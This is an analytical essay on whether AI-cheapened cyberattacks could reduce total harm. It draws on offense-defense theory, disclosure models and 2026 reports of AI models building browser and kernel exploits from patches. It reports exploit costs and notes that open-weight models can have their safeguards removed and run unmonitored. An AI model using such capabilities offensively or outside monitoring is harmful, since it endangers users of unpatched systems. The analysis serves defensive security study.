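# Can cheap AI-enabled offense ever leave the world safer overall?

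## What cheap offense is, and what would count as safer

Cheap offense means that an attack with a given effect takes less money, skill or time than it used to. AI is now reducing these requirements for attacks on software. Only a small number of specialists used to be able to write code that breaks into a modern web browser, but language models now do much of that work for the price of the computing time. People who work on biosecurity worry about a similar change there.

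There are four arguments that cheap offense could leave the world safer than if attack had stayed expensive, although the natural expectation is the opposite, since more people can attack and each can attack more often. Cheap searching might deplete the hidden flaws in software, because people would find and fix them faster than programmers write new ones. A run of visible attacks might push defenders to invest earlier. Victims that can retaliate cheaply might scare off aggressors, which strategists call deterrence by punishment (deterrence by denial works by making an attack unlikely to succeed). And owners might stop keeping everything valuable in one fragile place if almost anyone could break it.

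Whether any of this holds depends a good deal on what the words mean. "Attack is cheap", "attackers have the advantage" and "the world is less safe" are different claims, though they sound similar, and one can easily be true without the others.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. It is latent until someone finds it. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to break in, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet. An N-day is a public vulnerability that has a fix but stays open on every machine where nobody has installed it. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker first and the public later, usually after a fixed period, so that a patch exists by the time attackers read about the flaw. One risk is rediscovery,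 which means that someone else may independently find the flaw while the maker is still working on it.

Finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and running a campaign are separate jobs, each with its own cost. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* lists finding targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection as steps that still take time and resources. Writing the exploit was historically the step where expertise was scarcest. If AI makes that step nearly free, an attacker still has to pay for the others. A claim that offense is cheap therefore needs to specify what the attack achieves, because a thousand dollars may buy an exploit but not the theft of a bank's records.

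### The offense-defense balance

International relations scholars have argued for about half a century about whether attack or defense is easier, mostly with invading armies in mind. Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that offense has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. Later writers tried to define "easier" precisely.

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) measured the offense-defense balance as what the attacker must spend to succeed, divided by what the defender must spend to stop the attack. An essay on the blog The Course Correct, which applies this literature to AI and biotechnology, gives an example with invented countries. If invading Nationplace costs Countryland three times what resisting costs Nationplace, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. A ratio below 1:1 favors offense. The political scientist James Fearon,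 in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), instead used the value to a state of attacking its rival, minus the value to it of defending against the rival's attack. The balance shifts toward offense as this difference increases.

Cheap offense does not imply offense dominance, the condition in which attacking is cheaper or more rewarding than defending. Suppose an attack used to cost 100 and the defense that would stop it cost 50, and AI cuts those costs to 10 and 2. The attack is now ten times cheaper, but the defense is twenty-five times cheaper, so the ratio of attack cost to defense cost has risen from 2 to 5, in the defender's favor.

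On Fearon's measure the same numbers look worse. The cost of attacking has fallen by 90 and the cost of defending by only 48, so if the prizes and the odds stay the same, the value of attacking has risen by 42 relative to the value of defending. Both definitions are valid here. The cost ratio measures how much a defender must spend to keep up with an attacker, while the difference in values applies to a party that could take either role and has to choose, such as one of two rival states. A ransomware gang doesn't face that choice because it has little of its own to defend. For most attacks on software, the cost ratio is the more natural measure.

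A favorable ratio does not protect anyone by itself, however. The defender in the example is better off only after spending the 2. If a clinic spends nothing, an attacker who once needed 100 to breach it now needs only 10. Fearon similarly distinguishes judging a technology by the deployments states actually chose from judging it by the best responses open to them. Nuclear weapons favor defense when states keep them where a first strike cannot destroy them all, and would favor offense if they sat in bombers crowded onto exposed airfields. In software, many defenders have yet to adopt their best response during the transition, the period after attack becomes cheap and before defenses have adjusted.

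The balance can also stand still while harm changes. Fearon's example is an innovation that makes fighting less costly for attacker and defender alike, such as better battlefield medicine. It leaves the difference between attacking and defending where it was, and it may still make war more likely, because war now costs everybody less. (Fearon's reading of European history, in which war was less frequent when offense was stronger, is a further reason not to treat the balance as a gauge of danger.)

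### Whose attack, and for what aim

A technology does not have a single offense-defense balance, because the balance also depends on the target and the attacker's goal. The Course Correct essay treats the common assumption of a single balance as the most important misconception in the debate, and it illustrates the point with invented countries. With the same army, Countryland faces a balance of 3:1 if it wants half of Nationplace's territory, but 1:1 if it wants all of it, since Nationplace's small population cannot cover the whole country. Against the exposed coast of a third country, Stateground, the balance is 1:2.

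The same is true of software. A gang that will take any paying victim can skip well-defended networks, but an intelligence service that wants one ministry's files has to get past whatever defenses protect them. The same AI tool lowers the two attackers' costs by different amounts, and stopping each one takes different defenses. For example, a good backup may defeat a gang that locks up files for ransom, but it doesn't stop a spy from copying them.

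Swapping the roles gives another balance. The essay supposes that Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so that striking Countryland costs it only a sixth of what Countryland would need to defend itself. Multiplying 3:1 by 1:6 gives a compound balance of 1:2, and both countries now have a reason to strike first, even though Countryland is bad at attacking. Countryland might respond by building walls, which raise the 1:6 to 1:1 and calm that rivalry. But the walls also remove the fear that kept Stateground from using its secret stock of contagious pathogens, which was that the disease would come back across the border.

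The story is artificial, and a real government would presumably look at more than one neighbor before it started building, but the difficulty it illustrates is real. Fearon points out that one innovation can favor offense for an autocracy and defense for a democracy, and he thinks it is nearly impossible to work out an overall balance from the weapons and doctrines of a period. The Course Correct's essay tries averaging the balances of separate conflicts, but leaves open whether averaging is the right rule. To judge whether the world becomes safer, we can avoid this problem by adding up harms instead of averaging ratios.

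Fearon also separates the offense-defense balance from the balance of power. In the 1930s Germany saw what tanks could do for an attacker before most other countries did, and scholars have often described the period as one of offensive advantage. Yet by the 1970s, when both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had tanks, the usual view was that defense dominated on the front between them. Germany had gained power relative to neighbors that had not yet adapted.

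When attack is cheap for only a few, it mostly gives those few power, and the risk depends on who they are and what they want. For example, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing, it gave access only to invited organizations, and only for defensive research. The number of organizations eventually reached about 200, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, a trade-press report. Once attack is cheap for all, any one holder's restraint matters much less, because the least restrained person who can run the software can attack too. The phrase "AI makes attack cheap" covers both situations, but arguments that work for one can fail for the other.

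Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense also have effects. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that both the perception and the reality of easy conquest are dangerous, and that human action can shape both. The standard example is the First World War, which began after European leaders came to believe that new technology had made quick, decisive attacks possible. AI has already produced a small example. SecureWorld reported in a mid-2026 headline that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on a wider set of cyber skills and judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both statements may be true, since finding bugs is only one of those skills, but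 someone who read only the headline would overestimate what attackers could do. It is hard to say in advance whether that is bad, because a company that overrates attackers may fix its defenses early, while a government that overrates its own offense may start a conflict it cannot finish.

### Comparing two paths

"Safer overall" therefore means lower total expected harm than if attack had stayed expensive, not a better ratio. The total includes harm during the transition and in the later state, the costs of defense, and any irreversible losses. This definition compares two paths through the same years, only one of which can be observed. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) provides a precedent. It extends an earlier model of Fearon's to cover war as well as peace, and measures states' welfare as the net present value of their payoffs.

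A hypothetical example shows how the test works. Suppose that while attack is expensive, attacks and defenses together cost the world 10 a year, or 300 over 30 years. If attack becomes cheap, the cost rises to 40 a year for a 4-year transition, then falls to 4 a year for the remaining 26 years because the easy flaws are gone and defenses are better. The total is then 160 plus 104, or 264, so the path with cheap attack is safer by 36.

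The margin is thin, and modest changes to the assumptions remove it:

| Assumption | Attack stays expensive | Attack becomes cheap |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 300 | 264 |
| Transition lasts 6 years instead of 4 | 300 | 336 |
| Future harm discounted at 2% a year | 224 | 227 |
| Cheap attack adds a 1% chance of losing 5,000 | 300 | 314 |

The length of the transition matters so much because the harm comes first. Over its four bad years, the cheap path causes 120 more units of harm than the expensive one. It then causes 6 fewer a year, so it needs twenty quiet years to make up the difference. If the transition lasted five years, the two paths would cause equal harm overall. Discounting also counts against cheap attack because it gives less weight to the later reductions in harm, though whether anyone should discount future harm at all is a separate dispute.

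The last row introduces a rare catastrophe. A 1% chance of losing 5,000 adds 50 to the expected total and reverses the verdict, as would any chance above 0.72%. Only *added* risk counts, because a world of expensive attack has catastrophes too, and any that cheap attack prevented would have to be subtracted. Thirty years of records would most likely include no catastrophe this rare, so a long run of falling annual losses could not establish that the cheap path had been safer. The sum also gives no extra weight to a loss that nobody can repair.

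### What AI attackers can do in late 2026

AI has made exploits much easier to build. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them on its own. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which no source code is available, it built 8 complete exploit chains that gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. These are N-day attacks, in which the attacker uses a patch to find the hole it fixes and then targets people who have not yet installed the patch.

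Mythos Preview is a closed model, available only through its developer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) that the open-weight model GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that were already public in the code but had not yet reached users. Each exploit needed a single click from the victim.

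Cheap offense spreads from a few actors to everyone when open-weight models catch up with closed ones, so the length of that delay matters. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

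AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. The longer tests require a model to carry out an attack on a simulated network from start to finish. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. A full-length attempt cost around $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese open-weight model. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-run target.

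The newest result shows about the same lag as before, but the best model anyone can download is now more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports tests of both models on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. Neither model finished the hardest network.

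The gap looks shorter in general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. Some of the difference may be due to timing, because Lee and Barry published before Kimi's weights were released. Some of it depends on which skill a test measures. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at developing exploits.

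Attackers have begun to use these tools. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. So many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed in late October that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize.

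Developers cannot take back an open-weight model once they release it. AISI notes that users can remove the model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the warning as an admission that governments can no longer confine these abilities to people with good intentions. Defenders still have the lag before open-weight models catch up, which AISI treats as preparation time. For about half a year, those with access to the best closed models can look for flaws in their own systems before everyone else has an equally good tool for finding them.

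## Does finding flaws leave fewer for attackers?

A half-year head start helps defenders only if they remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Cheap searching could eventually leave attackers with little to find, but this argument from depletion holds only if three things are true. The number of flaws has to be small enough for searching to reduce it substantially. Attackers and defenders have to find largely the same flaws, because fixing one that no attacker would have found prevents no attack. And people have to fix flaws faster than programmers write new ones.

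Security researchers were already arguing about these premises in 2004, with much worse tools and data. One of them, Eric Rescorla, found little evidence that hunting for flaws was worth the effort.

### When disclosing a flaw reduces harm

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagines a researcher who has just found a flaw in widely used software and has no sign that anyone else knows of it. The researcher can keep quiet or tell the maker, who then publishes a fix that shows every attacker where the flaw was. Attackers then break into machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. Rescorla calls the damage from these break-ins the cost of public exploitation.

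Keeping quiet may cost nothing at all, since perhaps nobody will ever find the flaw again. But there is some probability, p, that an attacker finds it too. That attacker uses it secretly for a while, which adds a cost of private exploitation. Eventually somebody notices, the maker publishes a fix, and the public phase follows anyway. The expected cost of silence is therefore p times both costs together, and disclosure lowers expected harm only if

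p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost.

p has to exceed the cost of public exploitation divided by the combined cost of public and private exploitation. If public exploitation costs 100 and private exploitation costs 20, the threshold is 100/120, or 0.83. If private exploitation also costs 100, the threshold falls to 0.5. The test is hard to pass because disclosure makes the public cost certain, while silence only risks it.

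Rescorla thought attackers usually do little damage with a flaw while it is still secret, because an attacker who uses it widely will sooner or later hit a machine whose owner is paying attention. That seems right for a criminal gang, but less so for an intelligence service that reads one ministry's mail for three years and never attacks anyone else.

The condition leaves out time. If someone is bound to rediscover every flaw eventually, then p is 1 and disclosure always meets the condition, but most people would still rather suffer a given harm later. In Rescorla's most generous fit to the data, the average wait before rediscovery was about four years. With future harm discounted at 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more harm than discovery by a friendly researcher. At a discount rate of 12%, it has to do at least 52% more harm.

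Cheap search changes this part of the calculation a great deal. A short delay is worth little, so if the average wait fell to five months, roughly how far open-weight models trail closed ones, the same formula would require attackers' discoveries to be only about 1% more costly at the lower discount rate and about 5% at the higher.

There are two reasons to expect AI to shorten it. Searching costs so little that many more people can search far more code. They also use a handful of similar models, which are likely to find similar flaws. We can't tell from either reason how large p is now, and researchers disagreed widely about it even before AI.

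### The evidence before AI

If finding flaws leaves fewer to find, discoveries in any one version of a program should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from a public database run by the US standards agency NIST, estimated when each had entered the software, and looked for a decline. When he grouped the flaws by the year they were introduced, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He also examined four operating systems separately, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no reliable trend.

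Pooling all the data did produce a downward slope, with a half-life for flaws of about 2.5 years. But pooling exaggerates depletion, because a young program cannot yet contain old flaws. Rescorla could not rule out zero depletion.

He acknowledged a serious gap in his data, which did not measure how much effort went into searching. If twice as many people search a program in its third year as in its first, they can find flaws at a steady rate even as fewer remain. He also limited his conclusion to routine searches for new examples of known kinds of flaw, and accepted that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. His paper is therefore weaker evidence against using AI to search for flaws than it first appears.

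A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* answered with a smaller, cleaner data set. He took 39 flaws in version 2.2 of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prided themselves on security, and used the source code's history to find when each had entered and when developers had removed it. He tried ten statistical models on the monthly counts. Two fitted acceptably, and both implied that the stock of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. One gave an estimate of about 11 flaws remaining after thirty months, and the other gave 4, with an upper bound of 18. Ozment conceded that a model without depletion might fit as well, and he had picked OpenBSD partly because it favored the depletion hypothesis.

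He and Stuart Schechter extended the study to seven and a half years of data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They still found the decline, but it began later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. Flaws that were in the code from the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. That is close to the half-life that Rescorla had treated as his upper limit on depletion, so the later dispute was more about whether such a slow decline mattered than about how fast it was.

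Researchers disagreed more sharply about how often flaws are rediscovered. Ozment checked Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and confirmed that at least two people had independently reported 14 of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, or 7.7%. This is probably an undercount, because a second finder could enter the record only while Microsoft was still working on the patch. Two larger studies followed in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stockpile of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%.

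The two groups were probably measuring different things. Flaws that stay in a private stockpile are likely to be hard for others to find, while a bug tracker contains both easy and hard ones. However, none of the estimates comes near Rescorla's thresholds. At 5.7%, disclosure reduces harm only if secret exploitation is almost 17 times as harmful as public exploitation. At 20%, it must still be four times as harmful.

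### Why cheaper search hurts first

Rescorla's condition applies to one flaw at a time. To see what happens when both sides search much more, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers and defenders each find a share s of them, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers then find 1,000 × s flaws. If the two searches are independent, defenders miss a fraction 1 − s of those, which leaves attackers with 1,000 × s × (1 − s) flaws.

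| Share of flaws each side finds | Attackers keep, independent searches | Attackers keep, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 250 | 125 |
| 90% | 90 | 45 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 |

When each side finds only 2% of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones. Defenders' work therefore takes almost nothing away from attackers, but attackers don't have many flaws either. As search gets cheaper, the number of flaws attackers can use rises sharply until each side finds half of the stock, then starts to fall.

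The formula gives the same result for s and for 1 − s. If each side starts by finding 2% of the flaws, the number left for attackers returns to its starting level only when each side finds 98%. Even a model that let each side find three-quarters of the flaws would leave attackers with 188, more than nine times as many as they had when search was expensive.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe derived the same general shape in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In their models of software attacks and ground invasions, growing investment by both sides favors offense while investment is low and defense once it is high, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their models vary investment, but the table depends on coverage, meaning how much of the stock a search reaches. A tenfold increase in searching could take a lightly examined library from sparse to dense search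 in a week, but barely change the coverage of a browser that experts have studied for twenty years.

The least realistic assumption is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they run the same model with similar instructions, they will tend to find the same ones. With a correlation of ρ between the two sides' discoveries, attackers keep only 1 − ρ times as many flaws as they would if the discoveries were independent. The last column shows this for a correlation of 0.5. If both sides always find the same flaws, attackers keep none, however good or bad the search is. If AI raised the correlation above about 0.92, attackers would never hold more than the 20 they started with.

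Correlation also raises the rediscovery probability in Rescorla's condition, from s to s + ρ(1 − s). If each side again finds half of the flaws, an attacker finds half of what a defender discloses when their searches are independent, and three-quarters when the correlation is 0.5. A probability of 0.75 is well above the threshold of 0.5 but still below 0.83.

Attackers have good reason to look for flaws that defenders will miss. They can search where they think defenders have not looked, vary their instructions, or retrain an open-weight model on kinds of flaw that the standard version overlooks. Much of the depletion argument therefore depends on whether attackers take these steps and how well they work.

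Attackers left with fewer flaws may also still do about as much harm, because if a single flaw is enough to get in, holding 10 is about as useful as holding 20. In the independent version of the model, attackers have an even chance of ending up with no flaws only once each side finds more than 99.9% of them. Removing flaws helps defenders more when software has layers. An attacker who wants to take over Firefox usually needs one flaw to run code inside the sandboxed process that displays a web page, and another to break out of it. Removing 90% of the usable flaws in each layer removes 99% of the possible pairs.

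### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

People who receive AI-written bug reports say that different researchers often find the same bugs. Linus Torvalds created the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In May 2026 he complained of "enormous duplication", according to TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable*. Different people were running the same tools and reporting the same bugs, some of which the developers had fixed weeks before. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, anyone who finds a bug with AI must now treat it as public, because several researchers report such bugs to the security team at about the same time, often on the same day.

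Maintainers of other projects have had similar experiences. On an open-source security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley admitted being tempted to assume that others could easily find whatever a language model had found, and to give up on secrecy altogether. In reply, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed the kernel and several widely used DNS servers as projects whose maintainers seemed to agree. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity) noted several flaws that maintainers had apparently patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report.

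The closest available figure comes from OpenAI, which announced in November 2026 that an unreleased model had found 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,280 per flaw. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that a third of them were already under public discussion. If we read that third as a rediscovery rate, it is well above the estimates from 2017, and disclosure would pass Rescorla's test whenever secret exploitation does more than twice as much damage as public exploitation.

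This is a rough reading, because the people discussing kernel bugs in public are mostly defenders, and attackers do not file reports. All of this evidence shows that friendly searchers find some of the same flaws. It seems reasonable to expect similar overlap with an attacker who runs a standard model in a standard way, but no one has measured this directly.

Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) describes an autonomous system that confirmed 14,090 flaws across 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Nobody had reported 99.4% of them before. Such a low overlap with earlier reports is to be expected, because maintainers usually fix a flaw once someone reports it, so the next search can't find it. The figure mostly shows how little anyone had searched these projects. It doesn't measure how many of the 14,090 a second AI system would find if it started on the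 same day.

### Is the stock running down?

Firefox is the best-documented case. Early in 2026 its developer, Mozilla, worked with Anthropic to search the browser's code with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 contained fixes for another 271 flaws, according to *The zero-days are numbered*, which Mozilla published in April.

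Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. The bugs Mozilla has described from its recent AI searches include one that had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025.

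The better model accounts for only part of the jump from 22 to 271. Between the two searches, Mozilla's engineers built software that sends the model to particular files, has it write a test that triggers each suspected bug, and filters out duplicates. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) also mentions dozens of flaws they found with Opus 4.6 beyond those from the work with Anthropic. So the same model can find more flaws when people use it better, and a search that finds nothing may only mean that they used it badly.

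These figures show that defenders can find flaws in bulk, even in software that experts have examined for decades. They do not yet show that the flaws are running out. A much better tool can produce a record month whether it leaves many flaws behind or almost none, and people can tell which only by searching the same code again. Mozilla's engineers said in May that they had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs. If equally strong models, used with equal effort, found fewer flaws in later releases, that would be much better evidence of depletion than the April record.

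Project Glasswing covers far more software. The invited organizations search their own code with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic separately scans open-source projects. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The open-source scan had produced 23,019 candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that might turn out to be nothing. By November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), the open-source total had reached 37,966, which now included finds by other Claude models.

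Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by November and confirmed that 94.2% were real. But that rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, and the reviewers gave priority to candidates that looked serious, so it would be a mistake to apply it to all the candidates. The model tends to overrate severity. Of the 1,752 candidates it had marked as high or critical that reviewers had checked by May, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were that severe.

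The rate may not carry over to other kinds of software, either. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's essay *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) points out that in a cloud platform made of thousands of interacting services, a suspected flaw may be easy to spot in the code but very hard to confirm in practice. Schneier and Raghavan still think defense will probably win eventually, especially where software is easy to check and patch.

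Anthropic's records contain one small hint of depletion. The number of flaws it counted as reported to maintainers fell between October and November 2026. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of them had turned out to duplicate Anthropic's other findings. We would expect duplicates if the search had covered most of what it could reach, but also if one bug can crash a program in several ways. Finding a flaw doesn't leave fewer for attackers until someone fixes it, and maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws in the November count.

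The Linux kernel has had the most repeat searches, and the number of flaws found keeps rising. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes a keynote by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University, whose undergraduate students hunted for kernel flaws with AI. Their benchmark was a press report that Mythos had found 479. The students found about 300 with older GPT models, about 600 after copying the kind of workflow they believed Mythos used, and about 1,000 after training the models on the features of known flaws. By then they were finding bugs faster than they could write them up.

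OpenAI's 948 came three months later. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports close to 2,000 published flaws for each new version of the kernel, which has about 40 million lines of code. So far, none of this looks like flaws are running out, although the number of *published* flaws would also rise at first if the number remaining were falling.

The overlap between two searches is a better guide to how many flaws remain than the number each search found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. If 400 of the 479 flaws credited to Mythos were also among the 1,000 from Arizona State, and the searches were independent, the kernel would contain about 1,000 × 479 / 400, or roughly 1,200 flaws of that kind, and the students would already have found most of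 them. If only 100 were in common, the estimate would be about 4,800. Because similar tools tend to find the same flaws, the true total would be higher than either estimate. Developers could run this calculation on any program that two teams had searched separately.

### Harder flaws and stronger models

Long before language models, programmers automated part of the search for flaws with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk used almost three hundred open-source programs to measure how much adding machines helps. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time might require doubling the number of machines again.

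If AI search has similar returns, defenders never find quite every flaw, and their coverage rises only slowly toward 98%. Attackers face the same diminishing returns. An attacker who starts late can easily rediscover flaws that defenders have already fixed, but finding new ones takes exponentially more effort. As long as both sides use the same method, this favors whichever side has searched more.

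That condition fails when a new method arrives, because flaws that were hard to find before may become easy to find. Some of the bugs that AI found in Firefox had survived years of uneven fuzzing. In one of them, a table with more than 65,535 rows and a particular setting could overflow a counter in the page layout code. OpenSSL is among the most carefully audited libraries in the world, yet one AI system found all twelve flaws announced in OpenSSL's January 2026 release, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. Anthropic's dashboard has since listed another OpenSSL flaw, rated critical.

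If each new generation of models can find flaws that the last one missed, defenders will have to search everything again whenever one comes out. Whoever gets the new model first will then have an advantage, even if the other side searched thoroughly with the old one.

Mozilla's engineers expect discoveries of new flaws to end eventually. They reported that Mythos Preview missed no category of flaw that human researchers can find, and found nothing that an elite human could not have found. They infer that a smarter model would not uncover a further set of flaws beyond human reach. People designed Firefox in separate parts so that others could reason about it, and its defects are therefore limited in number and kind.

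This is a good argument for well-structured code, but the comparison supporting it could not include flaws that neither Mythos nor any human has found, which are the ones in dispute. The kernel results are also a reason for caution, because the count there tripled without a new generation of models.

Defenders can sometimes remove a whole category of flaws at once, which avoids diminishing returns. In recent years, several researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which the browser's scripting language builds its objects. Mozilla locked the templates by default rather than fixing the reports one by one. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they found many attempts at the same trick, all of which had failed.

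### New code

Even a search that found every flaw in today's software would miss the flaws programmers add later. If programmers add a constant number of flaws each year and defenders remove a constant share of the existing ones, the total settles at the number added divided by the share removed. With 200 new flaws a year and 20% removed, it settles at 1,000. If AI search doubles the share removed to 40%, the total falls to 500. But if AI also lets programmers write three times as much code of the same quality, they add 600 flaws a year and the total rises to 1,500.

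Fixing flaws also introduces new ones. In one of the models that fitted Ozment's OpenBSD data, every 100 fixes introduced about 15 new flaws. At that rate, patching still reduces the total number of flaws, but reducing it by 1,000 takes nearly 1,200 fixes.

Mozilla's engineers warn that as AI does more of the programming, software may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws could then multiply at least as fast as the ability to find them grows. Their confidence that the number of flaws is finite depends on modular design, which such complexity would undo. They therefore want critical software to stay understandable to people.

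The most practical reply is to search code before releasing it. If a developer catches a flaw before any user has the software, there are no unpatched machines to attack, so the harm from public disclosure in Rescorla's condition is zero. Any chance of rediscovery then justifies the fix. Searching before release also improves on the search model, since attackers cannot exploit a flaw that never reached a user, however easily they would have found it. In May, Mozilla was planning to have its system check each change as it entered the code. In his WeLiveSecurity piece, Tony Anscombe hopes that such checks will become routine and that the thirty-year backlog of old software will be a single large job, though he admits that this may be misplaced optimism.

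In open-source projects, though, attackers can read changes to the code before users receive them, which is how GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits. A check before release protects users only if it runs before the code is public, or if the developers release the changes quickly.

Searching for flaws before release still leaves the ones the search misses. Formal verification aims to rule those out with a mathematical proof. Someone states precisely what a program must never do, such as write outside the memory it has set aside, then proves that it cannot do so for any input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step. Within those limits, the program has no flaws of that kind for attackers to find.

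Labor has always been the obstacle to formal verification. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took experts 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, and in some of them it had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof. If verification keeps taking less labor, developers could verify the libraries that most other software depends on.

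The guarantees are narrow, though. One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or flaws unrelated to memory. Anthropic's dashboard lists one such flaw in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, that let an attacker skip authentication and gain an administrator's permissions.

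## Do repairs arrive before the attacks?

Depletion reduces the number of flaws left in a program's code, but a hospital's risk depends on which flaws are open on its own machines and for how long. That risk can grow even as the number of flaws in the code falls, because when a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can learn about the flaw while it is still open on machines that haven't installed the fix.

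### Flaws, machines and days

Exposure is the number of open flaws, times the number of machines without the fix, times the days they go without it. For example, suppose a company has 1,000 machines, its software vendors publish fixes for 100 flaws a month, and each fix takes 30 days on average to reach a machine. The delay in installing each month's fixes then causes 100 × 1,000 × 30, or 3 million, machine-days of exposure.

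If AI search raises the number of fixes to 1,000 a month and nothing else changes, exposure rises to 30 million machine-days. To get back to 3 million, the company has to install fixes ten times as fast, in 3 days instead of 30. Patching twice as fast would be an achievement for most companies, but exposure would still be five times what it was.

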